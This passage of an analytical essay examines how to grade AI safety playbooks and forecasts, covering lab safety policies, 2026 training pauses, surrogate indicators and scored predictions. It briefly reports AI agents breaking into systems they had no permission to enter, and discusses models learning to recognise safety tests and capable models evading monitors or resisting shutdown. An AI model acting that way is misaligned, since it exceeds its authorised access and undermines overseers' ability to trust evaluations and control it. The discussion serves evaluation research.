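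The choice of comparison affects the answer too. Lorica notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The philosopher Toby Ord also reached 1.4, by arguing that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, and that the test scores were the main part left public. He may be right, but the public can't judge the redacted evidence. All the scores come from tasks that are easy to grade, so they are an uncertain guide to messier research.

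A company that waits for a trigger everyone might agree on, such as AI being able to do all of the company's research without people, could act too late. METR made this point about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, saying that its argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automates it. An earlier warning sign gives a company more time to act, but people are more likely to dispute whether it has appeared.

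### What the choice of date changes

Two graders would treat the same clauses differently if one thought Chapter 2 began in October 2025, when the scores of Anthropic's models started to rise faster, and the other thought it would begin only when AI could replace human researchers.

| Bowman's advice | If Chapter 2 began in October 2025 | If Chapter 2 has not begun |
|---|---|---|
| Be ready to pause | Due; a company that isn't ready is late | Companies still have time to prepare |
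| Protect models from the most capable states | In force; graders can look for progress | Not in force |
| Assess every significant advance for danger | In force; company records would show whether it happens | Not in force |
| Solve alignment for systems far beyond human ability | In force, but the deadline is the end of Chapter 2 | Not in force |

The first grader has 25 goals to consider and the second has 19. They may also disagree about whether a company has failed. If a company could keep out most attackers but not the best-equipped states, the first grader would consider it behind schedule and the second would consider it roughly on schedule.

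They must also judge the company's record separately from the author's. Bowman expected many Chapter 1 tasks to be unfinished when Chapter 2 began. If a company reaches that point unprepared, it has not followed his advice, but his prediction has come true.

A grader who already admires or distrusts an author could easily pick the date that supports her opinion. She can guard against this by choosing a date before she checks any clauses, or by scoring the author under both dates.

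Anthropic says it has crossed its threshold of two, so a grader can now check whether it takes the security measures it planned. At the time of the filing, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its own safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

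### Why early triggers mislead

The first clauses of a playbook that graders can score are those whose triggers came early, often in situations close to those the author already knew, so they are not a random sample. An author could draw on decades of experience when advising what to do if a test turns up an ordinary security hole, but had no such experience to draw on for handling a system that outthinks its testers.

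A hypothetical playbook has 30 conditional clauses, 10 with early triggers and 20 with late ones. Eight of the early clauses are sound, but only eight of the late ones are.

| Stage | Clauses triggered so far | Sound clauses among them | Visible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early triggers only | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Half of the late triggers too | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All triggers | 30 | 16 | 53% |

A reader who checks at the first stage finds that 80% of the clauses tested so far are sound. The figure for all 30 clauses is 53%, and for the untested clauses, which she most needs to rely on, it is only 40%. The record gets worse as more triggers occur, and she may conclude that the author's judgment has declined, although he wrote all the clauses on the same day.

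A larger sample of early clauses would not help. If the playbook were ten times as long, 80 of its 100 early clauses would be sound. The reader would be more confident in her estimate of 80%, but the true figure of 53% would be well outside her 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for a difference between early and late clauses.

The bias could also run the other way. If 18 of the 20 late clauses were sound, the full record would be 87% sound, and the early clauses would make the author look slightly worse than he was. This might happen if the early clauses gave detailed instructions that soon went out of date, while the late ones stuck to broad principles. But it seems more likely that the early clauses make him look better than he was, because authors know less about systems that don't exist yet.

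### What the pauses of 2026 tested

Arguably, this period has partly begun, since incidents in 2026 led OpenAI to pause some of its training. In July, the company discovered that its AI agents had broken into systems they had no permission to enter. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. These events tested several pieces of advice.

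Bowman wanted companies to prepare so that they could pause quickly and survive doing so. OpenAI showed that a leading company can stop an important kind of training for some models at short notice, for two weeks, and stay in business. That was a much easier test than the pause Bowman had in mind, which had no guaranteed end and in the worst case could threaten a company's survival.

Restricting a dangerous model does not necessarily slow a company down. On 7 August, OpenAI confined a model called Astra to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical abilities in cyberattack. In the following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, while the power going to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total dropped by only about 2%. So the restrictions shifted work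 away from the model that caused concern but barely reduced training overall. A playbook author who recommends a pause should therefore say which of these effects he wants.

The evidence about Astra also came close to triggering the clause on critical models in OpenAI's 2023 framework. To grade that clause, an outsider would need to know both how dangerous the model was and how well the new safeguards worked.

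Karnofsky's Magma essay recommended using bad test results to argue for a general slowdown. Several leaders did this in September. Amodei cited the incident involving OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. OpenAI's chief scientist also called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). METR still found Anthropic advancing at about twice its earlier pace in October. There was little sign of the intended slowdown, though nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone if their leaders had stayed silent.

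These clauses all had early triggers and concerned systems that still needed a lot of human direction. The pauses provide almost no evidence about advice for systems that could hide their abilities from testers or resist shutdown.

### A promise rewritten before its test

An author or company can also change a conditional clause before its condition is met, as Anthropic did with its 2023 promise to pause. A year after the promise, Bowman described it as a commitment to stop releasing new models, stop scaling up, or both if the company could not fully and demonstrably deal with a risk.

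Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change added a second condition to the trigger:

Before: if safeguards fall short, pause.

After: if safeguards fall short and the company has a significant lead, pause.

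Suppose there is a 30% chance that safeguards will fall short at some point, and a 20% chance that the company will have a significant lead if they do. The old trigger requires only that safeguards fall short, so it has a 30% chance of being met. The new one also requires the lead, which reduces the chance to 6%. A pause is therefore much less likely under the new trigger, and so is any test of whether pausing works.

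Anthropic has an argument for the change. In June 2026, it held that a pause by one company would only change who was ahead, and called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. Carl Shulman raised a similar concern in his comment on Karnofsky's playbook, that companies outside an agreement could soon catch up. On Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic still promised in its stock market filing that October to admit outside evaluators by itself, but would take further steps to slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. If a pause by one company does no good, dropping the promise was sensible. But as far as outsiders know, the old trigger had never occurred, so Anthropic made the change without having seen what a pause would do.

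A grader should keep the dated text of each version and score the promise separately from the advice behind it. Anthropic did not keep its promise in its original form. That counts against anyone who predicted it would, but Karnofsky made no such prediction. Bowman wanted a policy under which even a company that scoffed at the danger would either behave safely or fail "in a very visible and accountable way", and the rewrite was at least visible. Whether a leading company should pause when its safeguards fall short remains open, and Anthropic is less likely to answer that question under the new wording.

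## What leading indicators can and cannot stand in for

Many of the most important clauses in AI safety playbooks have not yet been triggered. A reader who has to decide now whom to trust needs a leading indicator, something she can measure today in place of an outcome nobody can observe yet. She might count the companies that follow a playbook's advice, or check how well its author predicts events a year or two ahead. Medical researchers have a similar problem, because a trial that waits for patients to die can take decades. They often measure something available sooner, such as blood pressure, and statisticians have worked out when such a substitute is reliable.

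### Two conditions from medicine

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard for such a stand-in, which he called a surrogate. A test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions, which in simplified notation are:

Risk given S ≠ overall risk

Risk given S and the treatment = risk given S

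Here S is the record of the surrogate so far. The first condition requires the surrogate to move with the outcome, as blood pressure does with heart disease. The second requires it to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure throughout the trial, knowing which drug the patient took should not improve her prediction of heart disease. If it does, the drug also affects heart disease in some way other than through blood pressure.

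In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the first condition held and the second failed. People who have many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors hoped to save lives with drugs that suppress the extra beats. The trial tested three such drugs on patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Researchers stopped using two of them, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these two drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from heart rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

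An AI safety measure could fail the same way. Suppose that a company trains its models to pass a safety test and that models which pass cause fewer serious incidents. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | Models that pass | Incident rate if they pass | Incident rate if they fail | Overall incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| After, if the test captures the whole effect | 90% | 2% | 10% | 2.8% |
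| After, if models have learned to recognise the test | 90% | 7% | 10% | 7.3% |

Someone who sees only the pass rate can't tell the last two rows apart, even though the training more than halved the danger in one and increased it in the other.

Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might work for comparing two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, the number of forbidden actions a monitoring system catches could help a company compare two models under the same monitor. It would be a poor way to compare two monitors, because the better one would catch more even if the model behaved the same.

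Even a measure close to the outcome can be hard to define. Prentice considered using advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in trials of screening. The definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that the tumours it left out were almost harmless, but narrow enough that once a woman had an advanced tumour, earlier screening made no further difference to her chance of survival. Deciding what to include in a register of serious AI incidents would be difficult for the same reason. A register of disasters alone would miss most of the warning signs, but if it listed every broken rule, a company could improve its record by preventing the trivial ones.

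Even in medicine, few indicators meet Prentice's standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and the reporting guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One disastrous trial also doesn't show that indicators usually mislead. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticizes doctors for extending the trial's result to kinds of heart disease it never studied.

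Medical researchers can test a surrogate on data that include both the surrogate and the true outcome. Nobody has such data for AI catastrophes, so no indicator for a playbook can pass that test. A reader can still use Prentice's conditions to ask whether an indicator changes with the danger and whether the playbook's advice could affect the danger in ways the indicator doesn't capture.

### Capability and timing

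Indicators for playbooks fall into three groups. Capability and timing indicators track how capable AI systems are and how fast they improve. Adoption indicators track whether companies do what playbooks recommend, and effectiveness indicators track whether the recommended measures work.

Capability is the easiest leading indicator to measure, and people who follow the field can predict some of it well. In a survey that the research organisation Epoch AI helped analyse, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine learning research. They did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%. Epoch AI suggests this was partly because some of them thought companies would be reluctant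 to report high scores.

The respondents predicted effects outside the laboratory less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. An indicator that depends on a company's own ratings can also disappear when the company changes its framework. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating for persuasion, but nobody could score it because the company dropped that category.

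These indicators help show whether a trigger is near, including whether the pre-transformative period has begun. They are almost useless for judging the advice. A dangerous model's benchmark scores would be the same whether security measures prevented its theft or were useless. Epoch AI also warns that METR's test of machine learning research consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, so a high score does not mean that AI can automate real research.

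### Counting policies and promises

Adoption indicators are closer to what playbook authors hoped to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides several. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. All twelve policies published by December 2025 describe safeguards for released models, and eleven deal with model theft. Nine set conditions for halting a release, eight for halting development, and seven state an intention to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

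The count shows which provisions the policies contain, but those provisions may be weak. xAI's policy, for example, outlines thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". The count could also miss a major change. Anthropic's policy would still qualify as having conditions for a halt, even after the 2026 rewrite that made a halt much less likely.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept eight commitments, on subjects from testing models to protecting them from theft. Fifteen AI companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each of the 16 companies, two people separately searched its public documents up to the end of 2024 and decided whether it had met each indicator. They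 agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this average, but the scores of the individual companies fit 17%.)

A score of zero may mean only that a company did not disclose what it had done. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products received the points automatically. Every company earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta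 earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to what the White House wanted, so the gap may not show that early commitment led to better behaviour. They recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly so that the public can judge whether they changed anything because of it.

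Even if a playbook changed a company's behaviour, that would not show that the change made AI safer. Judged by how many doctors prescribed them, the heart drugs could have looked like an excellent result while patients were dying. Adoption fails Prentice's second condition whenever the same policy can be useful at one company and useless at another. It may also fail the first, because the companies building the most dangerous systems have the most reason to write policies, so more adoption could go with more danger.

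Most advice can work only if people adopt it. If almost no company protects its models from theft, the advice to do so has not yet achieved much, however sound it is.

### Testing the measures themselves

Effectiveness indicators are better evidence of whether a playbook's advice is good. A company can hire experts to try to steal a model and see how far they get. If they succeed easily, the company's security will not stop a foreign intelligence service. The company can also instruct a model to misbehave and record how often the monitors detect it. Unlike a count of policies, these tests can show that a measure does not work.

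A good result is harder to interpret. Monitors that catch 95% of staged misbehaviour might catch far less if a capable model chose its moment and knew how the monitors worked. The test then measures protection against the attacks its designers thought of, which may not be the ones that matter. A company can reduce this problem by paying outsiders to invent new attacks, but it can't test its monitors against an attacker more capable than any that exists.

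### Accuracy now and views about 2100

A reader could judge advisers by their short-term forecasts instead of judging their advice directly. If people who predict the next three years accurately also tend to agree about long-term danger, the reader would have some reason to trust their view.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out. From June to October 2022, it asked 169 people about dangers to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The organisers published the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

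Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three about language benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, where both groups overestimated progress. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing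 will change and one that extends the current trend.

The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A reader who followed the most accurate forecasters would therefore get no clear answer about how worried to be. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey of 2025, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later.

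This doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term questions. The tournament compared accuracy with opinions about 2100, and nobody yet knows whose opinions are right. Its measure of accuracy was also noisy, and noise weakens a correlation:

Expected correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill rather than luck. If reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.11, and a study of 169 people would detect it only about 30% of the time. The tournament is good evidence against a strong link between short-term accuracy and a particular view of the danger, but it could have missed a weak one.

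Near-term questions may also fail to separate the two sides because both mostly agree about the near term. In Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their views when no result will come soon enough to embarrass them. Another possible explanation is that the worried participants expected the danger to arrive late, so their ordinary short-term forecasts were consistent with their fears.

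### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Very few long-range forecasts by experts have ever been scored as probabilities. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022, all of them could be scored. In both years, the experts forecast which countries would openly become nuclear powers. In 1997, they also forecast which countries' borders would change.

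| Subject | Specialists' Brier score | Other forecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists did clearly better than non-specialists on nuclear weapons, while the small difference on borders could easily be chance. Both groups were almost perfectly calibrated on nuclear weapons. The specialists' advantage came from resolution (0.046 versus 0.023), meaning they were better at picking out the countries that would go nuclear. A test of calibration alone would have missed nearly all of this advantage.

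This is encouraging for anyone who hopes experts can forecast decades ahead, and it gives some support to judging people by their earlier results. Forecast errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders, where specialists had no advantage, as for nuclear weapons. A reader might therefore give more weight to a long-range forecast on a subject where specialists predict the near future better than outsiders.

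But the sample was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The statistical test of the specialists' advantage treated 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, although 10-year and 25-year forecasts about Pakistan largely depend on the same event. Tetlock and colleagues also checked how the scores would change if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. They present the study mainly as a reason to do better studies.

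They also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects. Countries had built bombs and redrawn borders before, so specialists could learn from past cases, but transformative AI has no past cases to learn from.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

Researchers can look for new indicators by asking people who disagree about AI risk what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 in its project *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 experts in relevant fields who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the danger.

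A question is a good crux only if its answer matters and the two sides expect different answers. To use invented numbers, suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25% and another at 1%, and the question is whether evaluators will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find such a system | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
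| If they don't | 17.5% | 0.5% | 17 points |

The worried person gives the discovery a 60% chance and the sceptic gives it 20%. The gap between them will be 27 points if the discovery is made and 17 if it isn't. If we use the midpoint of their forecasts, 40%, the expected gap is 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 17 = 21 points, three less than today. Had both given the discovery the same chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 24 points, as long as the worried person remained the more worried whether or not the discovery was made. Questions on which the two sides make similar forecasts therefore can't be expected to bring them together.

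One of the best cruxes the participants found, much like this example, was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The project estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other systems, was the kind of real-world evidence the sceptics had said could change their minds, but breaking into systems is not the same as self-copying and resisting shutdown.

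Discussion did little to close the gap either. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Both sides thought powerful AI was about 90% likely to arrive by 2100, but they differed on how quickly it would go far beyond human ability and on whether it would develop goals that threaten people.

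Sceptics cared most about evidence of new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment. Commonly discussed indicators, such as AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities, were weak cruxes. One of the strongest cruxes was whether participants' own peers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this is probably because participants would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. But this indicator could also spread correlated errors.

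With 22 participants, the project can't rule out better cruxes, and it invited readers to look for them. It also leaves open how much to trust the 2100 forecasts of whichever side turns out to be right about 2030. That may matter less for some decisions. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

These cruxes all concerned the size of the danger, but a playbook's reader also needs to know whether the advice reduces it. She could use the same method with two authors who disagree about a particular play. If the play concerns security, she could ask how each would change their view if hired attackers stole a model from a company that had followed all the advice. If both expect the theft to succeed and would still recommend the same measures, she would need a different question.

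## Scoring the parts that have resolved

Some people in AI safety have written predictions specific enough and old enough to check directly. Partial scoring means grading the claims that have resolved and reporting the rest as open. So far, graders have mostly tried it on forecasts, which predict events without recommending actions. Anyone grading a playbook can borrow their methods and learn from their mistakes.

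### Correctness times difficulty

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a story about how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the first three years. The grader picked out everything that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction, including statements as loose as "The hype is building", and gave each one two marks:

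- Correctness: 0 for clearly wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, 2 for clearly right.
- Difficulty: from 1 for something already generally known, through 3 for speculation that followed a trend, to 5 for something prescient with no trend to go on.

Multiplying the two gives a score from 0 to 10. The research group Arb had already used this scale on futurists such as Isaac Asimov.

| Year | Fully right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Share fully right |
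|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% |

(The published totals for the two middle columns of verdicts are 8 and 6, but the rows add up to 9 and 7. The published average for correctness, 1.43, doesn't fit the table either, which gives 1.34.)

This is a good record for a story that Kokotajlo never offered as a list of firm predictions. Every claim marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so he didn't miss anything that experts already agreed on. Asimov's predictions averaged only 0.82 for correctness, but they looked an average of 36 years ahead. The share of Kokotajlo's claims that were fully right fell each year, so his record for 2022 alone looks considerably better than his record for all three years.

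One person did nearly all the marking in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The grader changed several marks after hearing from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote a later scenario with Kokotajlo, but Lifland did not check every claim. A different grader can easily reach a different verdict. For example, Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, and the grader listed this among his three most impressive predictions. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier's (2026) interview with Kokotajlo about the story, counts it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year.

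Kokotajlo couldn't settle some of the claims himself. He told Collier that he had probably overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, but that his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge how wrong they were. He also said he was basically wrong about AI propaganda, which he had expected to spread widely, but later said there might be as much of it as he predicted without anyone realising.

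More careful marking would not fix two other problems. The grader decided in 2025 how hard each claim had been to foresee in 2021, and hindsight tends to make things that happened look easy to foresee. Multiplication also rewards bold guesses. Ignoring partial credit, a claim's expected score is:

Expected score = 2 × chance of being right × difficulty

A claim that repeats the expert consensus (difficulty 2) and is certain to come true scores 4. A wild claim (difficulty 5) with a 45% chance of coming true scores 4.5 on average. An author could therefore raise his average by replacing safe claims with wild ones. The Brier score removes this incentive because an author does best by stating the probability he believes, but it can't be calculated unless he states a probability.

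### The pace of AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than humans during 2027. In a podcast interview, Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but still expected many of the details to be wrong. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals they chose for their fictional AI. Simply counting hits and misses would penalise them for details they already thought unlikely.

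In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by estimating how fast real events were moving compared with the scenario's timeline. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule. If the scenario has a company's revenue doubling in six months and it takes nine, the pace is 67%. By early 2026, the overall pace was about 65%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But the company was worth $500 billion in October 2025, and the scenario had leading companies reaching that value in June.

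The 65% figure comes from averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power, and then averaging across categories. For the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress was mostly on schedule, so they raise any average that counts each prediction once. If those seven were exactly on schedule and the other eight, from four more categories, ran at half speed, the mean of the 15 predictions would be 73%, but the mean of the five category averages would be 60%.

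The authors prefer the average by category because they care less about computing power than about what AI can do with it. Correlated errors are another reason to prefer it, since seven forecasts about computing power probably share assumptions and so provide less evidence than seven independent ones. Their choice is also more credible because the average by category is the less flattering number.

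Graders disagreed even about a single test score. AI 2027 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project puts the actual best at 74.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) credits the same model with 80%, and calls a later model's 82% "remarkably close" to the forecast. The difference is probably due to whether a model gets one attempt at each problem or several. A score of 74.5% is about a fifth of the forecast rise, and 80% is more than three-fifths. Another check, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), reached its conclusion by mid-July 2025, when only about 13% of the time before self-improving AI appears in the story had passed.

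A measure of pace can also make a wrong starting point look like slow progress. The pace for how much AI speeds up AI research was only 17%. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that he and his co-authors had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025, and that it had since grown about as fast as they expected. Suppose an author thinks AI makes research 1.3 times as fast today and will make it 1.5 times as fast in a year, but the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3. The author predicted the gain of 0.2 exactly, but the pace is zero because the true figure after a year only matches his starting estimate.

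Verdicts on pace can also go out of date within months. According to the comments on Second Thoughts, the leading company's value was growing at 44% of the predicted pace in the early 2026 grading but was about on trend a few months later. In summer 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and averaging method, and used about 75% for its own forecasts. Some of the rise may come from changes in method, because the project had dropped older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025.

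Their biggest error in the new grading was about public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. They may be right, but if authors replace only the measures on which they scored badly, their records will improve even though their predictions were no better.

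### Cotra's ten forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She checked all ten forecasts in August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
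|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not yet |
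| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

If Cotra's probabilities are right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by 31 December, four easier ones and one harder one. In August, she thought AI was reaching these milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

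The mathematics paper shows how much a score can depend on wording. AI systems had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the systems could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she felt AI had beaten her forecast "in spirit". Her Brier score for that forecast is 0.64 if the task counts as done and 0.04 if it doesn't.

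Grading in August also introduces a bias. A forecast that AI will do something by the end of the year can come true in any month but can fail only when the year ends, so every forecast that resolves before then must have come true. Pokémon and the Olympiad would therefore give a 100% success rate even to a forecaster who had been wildly overconfident about everything else. With only those two resolved, Cotra's final Brier score over all ten could still be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.52.

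In the same January post, Cotra had forecast much larger changes, such as AI agents becoming so capable that a leading company could fire all its human technical staff and slow down by no more than 25%. Smaller milestones seemed to be arriving early, but she did not think this meant she should automatically raise those probabilities. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. People she respected had also told her in January that her predictions were probably somewhat too bullish. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives another reason for caution. Two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about when AI will match humans, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poorer guide to real ability.

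### Using AI to grade

Marking claims by hand is slow, so some graders have turned to AI. In the 2025 evaluation of Kokotajlo's story, OpenAI's o3-mini listed 29 predictions. The grader accepted 23 of them, including two they had missed. But the model also merged separate claims, invented dates and confidently graded a prediction about 2030.

The model's correctness marks for 2022 and 2023 differed from the human marks by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Measured against the human marks in the table above, marking every claim partly right would have done about as well, with an average difference of 0.74, and marking every claim fully right would have done better, at 0.47. The human grader sometimes searched the web, which the model could not do.

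That trial is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2026, Cotra delegated much of her grading to two newer models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Fable thought that AI had probably organised a birthday party without anyone documenting it, while Sol thought that forecast was probably still open, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable also thought at first that AI had made the four-minute film, but when Cotra asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. She still had to decide what her forecasts meant and whether the evidence was good enough.

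A reader of the AI 2027 grading asked ChatGPT 5.4 Pro to estimate the overall pace and posted its answer, 70% for mid-March 2026, in a comment to the AI Futures Project. This is close to the figure in the grading, but the model could easily have found that figure online, so its estimate may not be an independent check.

### From forecasts to advice

These exercises all grade forecasts of AI's capabilities and effects on the world. Good results are some evidence that Kokotajlo and Cotra can judge how close a playbook's trigger is. They are much weaker evidence about whether a security rule or a pause would work, because someone can forecast AI progress accurately and still choose the wrong response to it.

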